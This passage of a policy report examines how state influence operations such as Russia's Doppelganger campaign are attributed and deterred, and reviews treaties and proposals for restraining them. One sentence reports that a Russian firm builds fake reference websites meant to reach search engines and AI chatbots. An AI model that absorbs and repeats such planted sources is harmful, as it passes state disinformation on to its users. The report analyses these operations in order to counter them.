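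SDA appears to belong in the "state-ordered" group. In a 2024 court filing, an FBI agent testified that the Russian presidential administration directed and controlled the firm. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes chats from a workplace tool that SDA staff shared with officials. In the chats, a user who oversees funding writes that she is waiting for the go-ahead from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. A leaked spreadsheet identifies her as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official. Many of the leaked files have no clear author, but the chats agree with the FBI's account.

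The same leak shows how a proxy can mislead the police. In September 2025 a group left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, suggesting that French Islamophobes were responsible. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that "structures" of Russian intelligence had directed them. The leak contains a report on "Operation Pig's Head" with unpublished photographs of the heads before delivery, which a forger would have struggled to obtain. But the verdicts implicate Russian intelligence, while the files implicate SDA and the presidential administration, and all of them may have been involved.

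Another plan, apparently never carried out, was to desecrate a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. The planners expected arrests, so they required recruits who would believe they were working for the charity of Ukraine's first lady. Such a recruit could have confessed honestly and led the police to blame Kyiv. Investigators should therefore not rely on a proxy's word about who hired him unless payments or messages support it.

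Leaked documents can mislead as well. In June 2025 a video posing as an Al Arabiya news report claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) found a leaked internal report, created five days after the video was uploaded, that counted 19 "project contractors" who had shared the claim. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* argues that the documents connect Storm-1516, which others link to military intelligence, with the presidential administration. The documents show that SDA tracked the fake and probably helped to spread it. They are weaker evidence that SDA made it, because contractors like to take credit for other people's work, as Dark Clark's operators did.

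### Who should make the finding

| Who decides | Evidence it can see | What limits its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Secret and public evidence, and some company data | The government decides what to publish |
| VIGINUM (France) | Public data, which it may collect automatically | It belongs to the prime minister's services, though an ethics committee oversees it |
| EU diplomats and member states | Public data and what members share | Sanctions need unanimity, so one friendly government can block them |
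| Platform or AI company | Its own account records | It sells to governments and needs their permission to operate |
| Academic group | Public data and what companies share | It depends on grants and on companies for access |
| International expert body | What states and companies agree to hand over | Governments can withhold evidence and money |

The bodies that see the most evidence are usually the least independent. VIGINUM is a compromise because it works from public data, which lets outsiders check much of what it finds. It describes operations but leaves ministers to decide whether to formally blame a state. That separation protects its analysts from diplomatic pressure, but it also lets ministers stay silent when a finding is inconvenient.

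Academic groups often lack the platform records that could help them identify who is responsible. *Attributing Endless Mayfly* attributes a network of false news articles to Iran or an operator aligned with Iran, based on the network's structure, its themes and outside reporting. The researchers had only moderate confidence because they could not rule out that another state had staged it. Platform login records might have resolved that doubt.

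*Stateless Attribution* (2017), by a RAND team led by John Davis, proposed a more ambitious solution. Technical experts from companies and universities would form a consortium, with no government members, to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Microsoft paid for the study, and companies like Microsoft would have supplied much of the evidence, so the consortium would not have been independent of industry. The idea is harder to apply to influence operations because a hacked organisation can let investigators examine its servers, while the target of a false video usually has only the video. The consortium would therefore need a legal right to see the records of platforms and AI companies, and the DSA's access rules for vetted researchers provide only part of that right.

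The chemical weapons attribution team shows that governments can accept an international finding of blame, but governments created the team by a vote and can refuse to give it evidence. For influence operations, a panel of experts could decide which state is responsible, and elected governments could choose the response. A few panel members with security clearance could read secret files, but the published finding would have to be based on evidence that outsiders can examine. This would help governments too. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* reports the argument that holders of secret evidence need better open-source researchers if they want others to see their findings as objective.

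#### The American cuts and the 2026 midterms

The United States dismantled most of its public attribution work within a few months in 2025. Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. Congress had let the authority for the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's unit on foreign propaganda, lapse in December 2024, and in April 2025 Marco Rubio closed the small office that had replaced it. The federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who had worked on election misinformation and stopped funding a network that passed warnings to election offices. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the agencies' work.

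Rubio argued that the State Department's unit had censored Americans. He had some basis for this, since the Global Engagement Center had funded a group that also rated American news outlets. But banning the office from work on domestic speech would have met that objection without closing it.

The change affected voters more than intelligence officers. In October 2024, three federal agencies publicly blamed Russian actors for a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the day after it appeared. In 2026, news of a new Russian campaign came through the press. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a New York Times report of 18 September, which disclosed classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised the campaign. Officials told the newspaper that it looked less extensive and coordinated than some earlier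 efforts.

A month later two Democrats, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, described a briefing they had requested from Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton. They could reveal little because it was classified (Landay, 2026, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). The assessment covered China, Iran and North Korea as well as Russia (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). The agencies were evidently still collecting intelligence, and the lawmakers told reporters that their access had improved under Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

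Voters therefore heard about a classified finding from members of the party the campaign was attacking. The evidence they could examine came from Graphika, Clemson University, Alethea, the volunteers of Bot Blocker and companies' threat reports. Warner and Himes may have been accurate, but a Republican voter had reason to doubt them and no way to check. A law could remove this problem by requiring the agencies to publish a short finding within a set number of days, after briefing both parties together.

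### What follows detection

In 1961, when arms control experts were concentrating on how to catch violations, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection – What?" (*Foreign Affairs*) that a government thinking of cheating would care more about what happened after it was caught. It might count on the other side to argue over ambiguous evidence or find reasons not to act. Iklé's question applies well to the Doppelganger campaign, because nearly everyone who could respond to it did.

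#### Doppelganger

Since at least February 2022, SDA and a partner firm, Struktura, have copied the websites of newspapers such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel, using addresses that differ from the real ones by a few characters. The copies carry false articles against Ukraine and its allies. The operators spread links through fake accounts and advertisements, often abandoning a Facebook page after one advertisement. Readers in other countries cannot open an article meant for Germans, so foreign investigators find less. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022, since updated) records most of the responses to the campaign.

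| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU DisinfoLab exposes the campaign; Meta puts its advertising at about $105,000 |
| December 2022 | Meta names Struktura and SDA |
| June–July 2023 | VIGINUM confirms the finding; the EU imposes sanctions on both firms |
| October 2023 | France recovers an address that imitated its foreign ministry's |
| March 2024 | The US Treasury imposes sanctions on both firms |
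| September 2024 | The US Justice Department seizes 32 addresses; journalists publish leaked SDA files |
| October 2024 | Britain imposes its first sanctions |
| July 2025 | The US Treasury imposes sanctions on Aeza, which hosted part of the campaign |
| May 2026 | Britain imposes sanctions on 49 SDA staff; journalists publish a second leak |

The campaign continued anyway. Check First's *Influence by Design* found that Meta had run more than 8,000 political advertisements tied to SDA, some after the firm came under sanctions. Meta removed over 5,000 accounts and pages in a few months of 2024. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) still found the campaign's content on X that November, two months after the seizures. The second leak covers operations throughout 2025, and DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) describes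 a network of copied sites, Telegram channels and bots on X.

SDA has also moved on to new targets. Its plans for 2026 include a "self-filling knowledge base" for Germany, which already held more than 200,000 pages. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that such fake reference sites are meant to reach search engines and chatbots. The sanctions do not explain the firm's interest in subtler methods, because a document from May 2023, two months before the EU acted, already proposed abandoning "overtly pro-Russian messages" and organising protests abroad.

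An operation that survives the responses to it may still have become smaller or more expensive, and no one can observe how Doppelganger would have grown without them. Doppelganger remained weak. Data from two of its servers, which Bavarian intelligence published, show 828,842 clicks on 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 104 clicks each. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and concluded that others had overestimated the operation's impact. They also found that countermeasures did not have their intended effect and that SDA used them to strengthen its position.

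The leaks may have hurt SDA more than the sanctions did, by making it spend time watching its own staff instead of working on its targets. After the first leak, Zakharova demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings. By June 2025 SDA was physically disconnecting laptop cameras and microphones, and a colleague of its director, Gambashidze, was reporting his movements to Zakharova.

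#### Exposure, indictments and an annulled election

Exposure works best against governments that have to answer to a press and a parliament. After Meta and Twitter removed the pro-Western accounts in 2022, the Pentagon ordered an audit of its covert online operations, the Washington Post reported that September. By contrast, after VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, the network was publishing millions of articles a year.

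American prosecutors indicted 13 Russians and three companies in February 2018 over the Internet Research Agency's work in the 2016 election. None of the 13 has stood trial. In 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against Prigozhin's company Concord, whose lawyers had demanded the government's evidence even though no court could punish the company. Also in 2020, people linked to the agency were running a fake news site that hired real freelance journalists. In November 2022 Prigozhin boasted that he had interfered in American elections and would continue. EU DisinfoLab notes that in 2024 Meta tied another network, active in France, Poland and Moldova, to people formerly associated with such operations. Prigozhin's organisation broke up only after his mutiny in 2023, and parts of it survived.

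The indictments were also useful whether or not a trial followed. They set out names, dates and methods in enough detail for researchers to recognise the same habits later, and they made it unsafe for the defendants to travel to countries that extradite to the United States.

Romania's annulment of its 2024 presidential vote is the most drastic response so far. George Simion, who inherited much of Călin Georgescu's support, won the first round of the new election in May 2025 with 41% but lost the run-off. Georgescu had received 23% six months earlier. On the day of the run-off, Romania's foreign ministry said it again saw signs of Russian interference, in a campaign of false news on Telegram and other services. The annulment removed a result that the court considered tainted, but it did not stop the interference and may have added to the anger that Simion drew on.

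### A deterrence calculation

The chance that an operation leads to a penalty depends on three steps. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, investigators detect an operation with probability 0.6. They attribute a detected operation with probability 0.5, and a government penalises an attributed one with probability 0.4. The chance of a penalty is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

To deter the operation, 12% of the penalty must exceed the gain, so the penalty must be more than 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3, times the gain.

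| Change | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 8.3 |
| Detection rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 14% | 7.1 |
| Attribution rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 14.4% | 6.9 |
| Penalty after attribution rises from 0.4 to 0.5 | 15% | 6.7 |
| Penalty after attribution rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 24% | 4.2 |

The same increase of 0.1 helps most where the probability is lowest. The last factor, the probability of a penalty, is also the easiest to raise. Better detection needs analysts and platform data, and better attribution may need spies or luck, but a government can decide to penalise whatever it has already proved. A law could require ministers to act within 60 days of a finding or explain to parliament why they have not. The drawback is the harm to diplomatic relations. Landay notes that President Trump had eased sanctions on Russia in the weeks before Warner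 and Himes spoke, and better detection would not offset such a policy.

Doppelganger shows a weakness in the model. Investigators detected the campaign and named the firms, and three governments penalised them. All three probabilities in the model were therefore effectively 1, yet SDA carried on. Either the penalties hurt the Kremlin less than the campaign benefited it, or the Kremlin gains something that the model omits. A freeze on British assets, for example, has little effect on a translator in Moscow who has none.

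The omitted gain is probably attention. According to one leaked message, active influence campaigns help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower". The report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of news stories about the attack. After vandals damaged hundreds of German cars, a colleague told Zakharova with evident pride that Deutsche Welle was covering the story. A contractor has its own reason to welcome press coverage, which helps justify its next budget even when the state gains nothing.

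Suppose each public attribution gives the operator publicity worth *N* and leads to a penalty *F* with probability 0.4. On average, attribution then hurts the operator only if *F* is more than 2.5 times *N*, and rewards it if *F* is less. If *N* is as large as the original gain, the penalty needed to deter the operation rises from 8.3 to 10.8 times that gain, because the operator also collects *N* in the 30% of cases that end in attribution ((1 + 0.3) ÷ 0.12 = 10.8).

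Against such operators, a government should prefer responses that disrupt their work without advertising it. It can seize web addresses, cut off payments and warn the targets privately. When it does publish an accusation, it can include audience figures. A low figure, such as about 100 clicks per fake, would embarrass operators who report to the Kremlin. The government should publicize its findings more widely when many people have already seen the fake, because they need the correction.

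### Guarding against wrong and partisan accusations

In October 2020, 51 former American intelligence officials signed a letter about emails that reportedly came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. They wrote that the emails' emergence had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Biden cited the letter in a debate, and the laptop later proved to be genuine. The officials had relied on content and timing, the weakest evidence, and readers ignored their caveat.

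Governments also make accusations of foreign interference. *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* recalls that American officials suspected foreign involvement in the movement against the Vietnam War and used unconstitutional surveillance on Americans. In October 2026, CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* reported that lawmakers had prepared for the possibility that President Trump would allege foreign interference and refuse to accept the midterm results. If a rule attaches serious consequences to a finding of interference, governments have more reason to make a false one.

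Wrong accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be blamed either way has less reason to follow the rules. In the example above, a state that runs an operation faces a 12% chance of a penalty. If it would face a 3% chance even when innocent, running the operation adds only nine percentage points, and the penalty has to be 11.1 times the gain to deter it.

The standard of proof should rise with the harm that a mistake would do.

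| Response | What the authority should have to show |
|---|---|
| Removing accounts | False identities and coordination, with no need to name a state |
| Public warning | The likely country, marked as provisional, with likelihood and quality of evidence stated separately |
| Sanctions on a person | That person's own role, in written reasons that a court can review |
| Formal accusation against a state | That the state directed the operation, from at least two independent kinds of evidence |
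| Annulling an election | A serious breach and its probable effect on the result, proved at a hearing |

Britain's sanctions notices are a useful model for the third row. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) gives each person a separate entry with the measures imposed and a statement of reasons. Ministers need only "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement. This low standard is acceptable for an asset freeze because the person can ask the minister to lift it and then go to court, but it would be far too low for accusing a state. Courts do catch errors. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled sanctions on Prigozhin's mother because the EU had relied on little more than the family tie.

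Romania's court annulled the vote within days of the release of declassified intelligence files. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that such a decision should not rest on classified intelligence alone. That advice protects candidates, but it may also leave an agency with a genuine secret source unable to prove its case in time. If a hearing can't be held before the next round, postponing that round for a fixed number of weeks would do less harm than cancelling a vote based on evidence nobody can contest.

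A draft clause on publication could require the authority to release the web addresses, account names and archived posts that support its finding in a form that others can analyse, as Meta did in 2024 with more than 6,000 technical indicators on Doppelganger. Evidence that would expose a source could go to a judge or to the panel members with security clearance, who would state publicly whether it supports the finding. The authority should also list the alternatives it considered, including a false flag, and explain why it rejected them.

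The accused needs a chance to answer before the finding becomes final. For a state, 48 hours may be enough when a vote is close, and the authority can issue a provisional warning in the meantime. The authority should publish the state's answer beside the finding, even if it is a bare denial, because a later leak may prove the denial false. Private people need more time and protection. The leaked SDA chats include discussion of placing interviews with a retired American general, who told reporters that he did not recall the interview. The files do not show that he knew whom he was dealing with. An official finding should leave out the names of people like him unless there is evidence that they knew. Any correction should reach the same audience as the original accusation.

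## Writing an agreement between states

A government that accuses another of running a covert campaign has to say which rule the campaign broke. For most documented operations, lawyers disagree about whether such a rule exists. An agreement could settle that question in advance if the parties can name conduct they are all willing to give up.

### What international law already forbids

International law forbids states from intervening in each other's internal affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Intervention is unlawful if it concerns something the target state may decide for itself, such as its political system, and if it uses coercion. Elections meet the first condition, so the dispute is about whether deceiving voters amounts to coercion.

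Many lawyers think that deceiving foreign voters does not count as coercion. A deceived voter still chooses, and states have aimed propaganda at each other for centuries without treating it as unlawful. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), in which a group of experts applied existing law to cyber operations, separates coercion from persuasion and propaganda. But Michael Schmitt, who directed the manual, argued a year later that hiding the speaker can make a message coercive, because voters who do not know that a foreign state is addressing them cannot weigh the message properly. On that view, a Russian broadcaster could lawfully publish an argument that a false American persona could not. However, almost any planted newspaper article would then count as coercion. Jens Ohlin, another law professor, would drop the concept of coercion for these cases and rely on a people's right to self-determination.

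Governments have taken positions between these. Germany wrote in 2021 that disinformation could resemble coercion if it deliberately incited riots that seriously disrupted an election. New Zealand said in 2020 that a long, coordinated disinformation campaign could be a violation if it significantly undermined a country's public health work in a pandemic. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines might meet that description, although nobody measured its effect.

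A fake that sends voters to the polls on the wrong day is the easiest case to call coercion, because it takes their vote away. The false accusation against James Talarico is much harder to describe that way, and the school events that Dark Clark arranged in Peru are harder still.

The classification determines how the injured state may respond. It may answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation towards the offender. It may answer a merely unfriendly act only with steps that were lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. If a treaty named specific acts as breaches, the victim would not have to argue that they were coercive. Governments have tried this before, and Baade's *Fake News and International Law* treats two of their attempts, from 1936 and 1953, as relevant law alongside the ban on intervention.

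### The broadcasting convention of 1936

By the mid-1930s, radio let governments speak directly to foreign populations. A conference in Geneva agreed on rules for it in September 1936. Under the *Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, which the League of Nations published in 1937, each party undertook to:

- stop broadcasts from its territory that would incite people to act against another party's internal order or security;
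- ensure that its stations did not incite war against another party;
- stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that those responsible knew, or ought to have known, to be incorrect, and have such statements corrected quickly;
- ensure that stations checked their international news, "especially in time of crisis".

These duties applied to government stations as well as private ones, so the parties were limiting their own speech. The convention set up no monitoring body and hardly needed one, because anyone with a receiver could hear a breach. A party with a complaint had to try diplomacy first and could then go to arbitration or to the Permanent Court of International Justice, though no such case ever reached the court.

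The states whose propaganda most worried the others stayed out. Italy took a prominent part in the talks, then withdrew its delegation the day before the signing, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). Germany, Japan and the United States never joined. The Soviet Union signed with reservations, and a British minister told Parliament in May 1938 that the Soviet government had not ratified (Hansard (1938)). About twenty states had joined by 1940, among them Britain, France, Brazil and India.

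Hansard (1937) records a British member of Parliament, Lieutenant-Commander Fletcher, raising this problem. He asked whether the convention would stop Britain from answering hostile broadcasts, and whether Britain should ratify while countries outside it carried on. Viscount Cranborne replied for the government that most of the duties applied only between the parties, and that the rest prohibited falsehoods on questions of fact but did not affect the right to make propaganda. Britain ratified the next month. The convention restricted it little, and in January 1938 the BBC was able to begin broadcasting in Arabic, partly to counter propaganda from Italy, which had not joined.

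The United Nations' treaty record, *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, shows that the Soviet Union finally ratified the convention in the early 1980s, while jamming Western radio stations. It refused to let other parties take it to court without its consent, and declared that it could take "any measures to preserve its interests" if others broke the convention or otherwise harmed those interests. Five allied governments joined in 1984 and 1985, most with similar statements. Britain objected that such a declaration, if it had legal effect, would defeat the convention's purpose.

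The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice between 1982 and 1985 that they would leave the convention. France explained that its new broadcasting law, which had ended the state's monopoly, did not seem compatible with the convention. A government that no longer controls its stations can hardly promise what they will broadcast. The governments joining at the time still ran all the stations in their territory, so the duty was easier for them to meet.

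Russia is still a party, so on paper it has a duty, at least to the other remaining parties, to stop broadcasters on its territory from knowingly telling harmful falsehoods. But those parties, which include Norway and Sweden, cannot take Russia to court without its consent.

### The right of correction, 1953

The drafters of the United Nations' *Convention on the International Right of Correction* avoided having to judge truth. Its preamble concedes that no international procedure could practicably verify news reports and punish false ones. The convention gives states a right of reply, which works in four steps:

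1. A government that considers a foreign news report false sends its own version to the governments of the countries where the report appeared, with the original text and evidence that a correspondent or news agency sent it from abroad.
2. Each receiving government has five days to pass the reply to the news organisations working in its territory, whatever it thinks of the facts.
3. If a government fails to do so, the complainant can take the reply to the UN Secretary-General and may treat that government's own replies the same way.
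4. The Secretary-General publicises the reply within ten days.

The idea divided governments from the start. The UN General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the International Right of Correction* in 1952 by 25 votes to 22, with 10 abstentions, and it did not get the six ratifications it needed until 1962. Fewer than twenty states have joined, including France, Egypt and Cuba. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China never did. There is little sign that anyone has used it. Members had the unwelcome duty of circulating foreign governments' statements, however dishonest, and gained little in return because newspapers were free to ignore them.

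The convention's method is still useful because the record shows whether a government passed on a statement within five days, and nobody has to rule on who was right. But the convention covers only dispatches from identifiable correspondents and agencies. A foreign ministry could have used it to answer a hostile wire report, but not the false Al Arabiya video about a Dubai apartment, because no news agency had sent it. Five days would also be too slow for a fake released during voting.

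### The Russian and Chinese code of conduct

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct for information security to the General Assembly. They submitted a revised version with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in January 2015, but the Assembly adopted neither version.

The case for the code is stronger than its sponsors' record suggests. Unlike most current proposals, it dealt directly with what governments do. In the 2015 version, states would have pledged not to use information technology to interfere in each other's internal affairs or to undermine their political, economic and social stability. The wording did not require interference to be coercive, and it would have covered both Storm-1516 and the Pentagon's accounts. Four of the six sponsors are in Central Asia, where the accounts later linked to the US military promoted pro-Western narratives.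 Small states with weak media had reason to want such a rule.

Western governments objected mainly to another pledge, which in the 2011 text would have committed states to cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Even an entirely accurate exile newspaper or human rights report could do that. The 2015 version narrowed the pledge to information that incites terrorism, separatism, extremism or ethnic and religious hatred, but governments can stretch those words too. Russia's Supreme Court, for example, banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremist in 2017.

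Even the better clause did not distinguish open from covert speech, so a foreign broadcaster criticising the Chinese government under its own name could count as interference, just as a false persona could. The code also had no means of checking compliance, and Russia's Internet Research Agency was already posing as Americans when Russia submitted the second version.

A drafter could keep the non-interference pledge, limit it to operations that hide their sponsor, and delete the duty to curb content. If Russia and China accepted that version, it would be good evidence that they want mutual restraint, whereas if they insisted on the deleted duty, that would support the censorship objection.

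### Proposals on the table in 2026

The proposal closest to a treaty on covert AI content is the Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement, by Sophie Kent, a cadet at the US Air Force Academy. *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*, published in Modern Diplomacy, models the agreement on arms control and the Geneva Conventions. States would require a standard label on all AI-generated or AI-altered media meant for the public. They would also pass laws to punish officials, contractors and private individuals who deliberately distribute such media without disclosure, above all in diplomacy, elections and emergencies. Diplomatic pressure, sanctions or tariffs would push reluctant states to pass those laws.

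The second part of Kent's plan is the valuable one because it names government personnel. But each state would prosecute its own staff, and a state that ordered an operation will not prosecute the people who ran it. The Geneva Conventions address this by requiring every party to search for people accused of the gravest breaches and to try them or hand them over, whatever their nationality. Kent's plan has no equivalent. It mentions continuous monitoring but not who would do it, what they could inspect or how they would establish a breach. Most of an arms control treaty is devoted to these matters. The sanctions also apply only when a state lacks the required law, so a state that passed the law and ignored it would face none. The agreement covers only synthetic media, so it would miss Dark Clark's human researchers.

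Ajunwa and Chang's plan has much stronger mechanisms. A dispute body run jointly by the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the World Intellectual Property Organization would offer technical mediation, then binding arbitration, then an appeal. States could respond to serious violations with trade sanctions or by blocking AI systems that do not comply. The parties could update technical standards without renegotiating the treaty, as they do under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. These measures suit duties on AI developers, whose products are traded across borders, but do little about intelligence services, which do not sell products. A state could also invoke the WTO's security exception. The appeal stage would be fragile, because the WTO's own appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

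The UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity, which Secretary-General António Guterres launched in June 2024, are recommendations to governments, companies, advertisers and the media. The UN policy brief that preceded them asked everyone, including governments, not to use, support or amplify disinformation for any purpose, but no one monitors whether they comply.

Technical bodies have made more progress on provenance. The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, led by the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU) and two other standards organisations, has published a survey of existing standards and a guide for policymakers, according to BetaNews' *International collaboration aims to combat deepfakes and AI misuse*. Neither document imposes obligations. But if an agreement required ministries to sign their videos, software in one country would have to recognise signatures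 from another, and the Collaboration is best placed to arrange that.

The two most prominent diplomatic efforts concern other dangers. One is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, whose signatories commit to evaluate the most advanced models, share warnings of serious incidents and hold developers responsible. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not governments' own influence operations. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies. Neither the United States nor China signed, and a French safety group said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatory governments also agreed to offer confidential channels to whistleblowers who report systemic risks, and they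 could open those channels to people who work for influence contractors.

Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI stays out of the hands of "bad actors". None of the aims suggests that governments could be among those bad actors. The G20 is better suited to restraining governments than the draft is, because its members include the United States, China and Russia.

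| Proposal | Does it bind states' own conduct? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement | Indirectly, through domestic laws that cover officials | Nobody named | Pressure, sanctions or tariffs on states that do not pass the laws |
| Ajunwa and Chang's provenance rules | Hardly; they are aimed at AI developers | A WTO–WIPO dispute body | Arbitration, trade sanctions, blocking of AI systems |
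| UN Global Principles | They ask but do not bind | Nobody | Nothing |
| ITU-linked standards work | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Not on influence operations | National authorities and outside evaluators, for AI models | Nothing specified |
| Manchester Compact, as planned | Not on influence operations | Independent experts, for developers | Not yet drafted |

### Narrower bargains

When negotiators cannot agree on how to check a rule, they can drop the part that needs checking. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests and banned the rest. A similar approach to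 influence operations would leave out most covert persuasion and keep a few rules whose violation others can see.

Four candidates differ in how easily that happens. It helps to separate seeing that something is false from knowing who made it.

| Clause | Can others see a breach? | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline for authenticating statements | At once: the other side does not answer in time | Whether an answer is honest |
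| Declared, signed official channels | Missing signatures, yes, with free software | Undeclared accounts, until someone traces them |
| No fakes about voting procedures | The falsehood, yes, by checking election rules | Who made it |
| No impersonation of leaders in a crisis | Usually, once the leader denies it, though leaders can lie | Who made it |

Any of these also needs some shared interest. As Daley observes, verification cannot create a wish for restraint where none exists. Fakes of leaders are a promising subject for agreement because both sides in the war in Ukraine have suffered from them. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. In June 2023 hacked stations in Russian border regions carried a false address by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and mobilisation. Neither fake lasted long, but between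 nuclear powers on the edge of war, even a brief false order might do serious harm.

Soldiers will object that sending false orders to an enemy is a traditional ruse of war. The clause could therefore exempt what warring states do to each other, except for statements about nuclear weapons.

The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow is a good model for a hotline. It carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. A modern version would let a government send a recording and ask whether it was genuine, and the other government would have to send a signed answer within, say, 15 minutes. Regular tests matter because a line can fail for political reasons. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. If a party skipped its daily test, the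 others would know before a crisis that they could not rely on the line. Each government might also authenticate a statement in public, much as the 1953 convention intended, by posting the signed answer on its declared channel.

The voting clause has to define its subject closely. Matryoshka's celebrity deepfakes urged people not to vote, which is an opinion, however dishonest the messenger. The 2024 video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania misrepresented how officials handle votes, and a clause limited to dates and polling places would miss it. A draft could read:

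> Neither a party nor anyone it pays or directs shall circulate false information about when, where or how people may vote in another party's elections, or fabricated recordings of ballots being cast, moved or counted. A party that receives evidence of such conduct shall state within 24 hours whether it, or anyone it pays or directs, is responsible.

The wording covers paid or directed persons because governments have long acted through others and denied responsibility. In 1933, when the United States recognised the Soviet Union, Moscow promised to restrain organisations under its control, including those it funded, from subversive agitation in America. Two years later Washington protested that American communists had taken part in a congress of the Communist International in Moscow. The Soviet government replied that it was not responsible for that organisation, and the United States took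 the matter no further. Moscow's promise covered proxies, but there was no procedure for establishing whether the International was a Soviet proxy. An agreement on voting fakes would need such a procedure, such as an expert panel that can find a state responsible without its consent.

Narrowing an agreement does not in itself make it easier to keep, so the best clauses cover acts that a state gains little from committing and would hate to suffer. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a cheater expected to gain 4 and stood to lose 10 if the deal collapsed, so investigators had to catch 40% of violations. If a narrower deal cut both figures by the same proportion, they would still have to catch 40%. But suppose that a fake about voting procedures is worth only 0.4 to the state that makes it, while a deal protecting that state's own elections and crisis messages is worth 2.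 Investigators would then need to catch only 20%.

The four clauses could start separately. Daley describes how an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for monitoring nuclear explosions before states concluded the full test ban treaty. Governments could run a joint trial of the hotline and the signature checks in months, without first agreeing on anything else.

### Is an agreement with likely cheaters worth having?

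Supporters can favour an agreement without believing that Russia or China would comply. Victims could point to a breach without having to argue over whether they were coerced, and allies could agree in advance how to respond. An agreement would also give officials inside a violating state a reason to refuse an order or leak it. The usual precedent is the treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated it, but because the treaty existed, its programme was a crime that it hid and later admitted, and few people today defend having such a programme.

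This argument depends on how the agreement defines a breach, who can establish one, and what happens then. Unless the agreement specifies these, the standard is too vague to use. The 1936 convention binds Russia, but nobody has invoked it effectively against Russia's state broadcasters.

Opponents answer that the agreement would restrain only honest governments. Democracies have courts, reporters and parliaments that expose their violations, as Reuters exposed the Pentagon's. An autocracy can sign, deny everything and continue its operations. Fletcher's question in 1937 was an early form of this objection, and the reply he got still holds for some clauses. Britain lost little by promising not to broadcast known falsehoods, because it did not need them to answer Italy. The objection matters for clauses that would stop a democracy from doing something lawful and useful. A ban on all covert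 influence might do so, in the view of people who run such operations. A ban on fakes about another country's polling places would not stop a democratic government from doing anything it could defend in public.

The objection also depends on the exit clauses. A party should be able to suspend its duties towards a violator after the panel's finding, as the 1953 convention let parties do with replies. The hotline should be exempt from suspension, because the parties would need it most in a crisis with a known violator.

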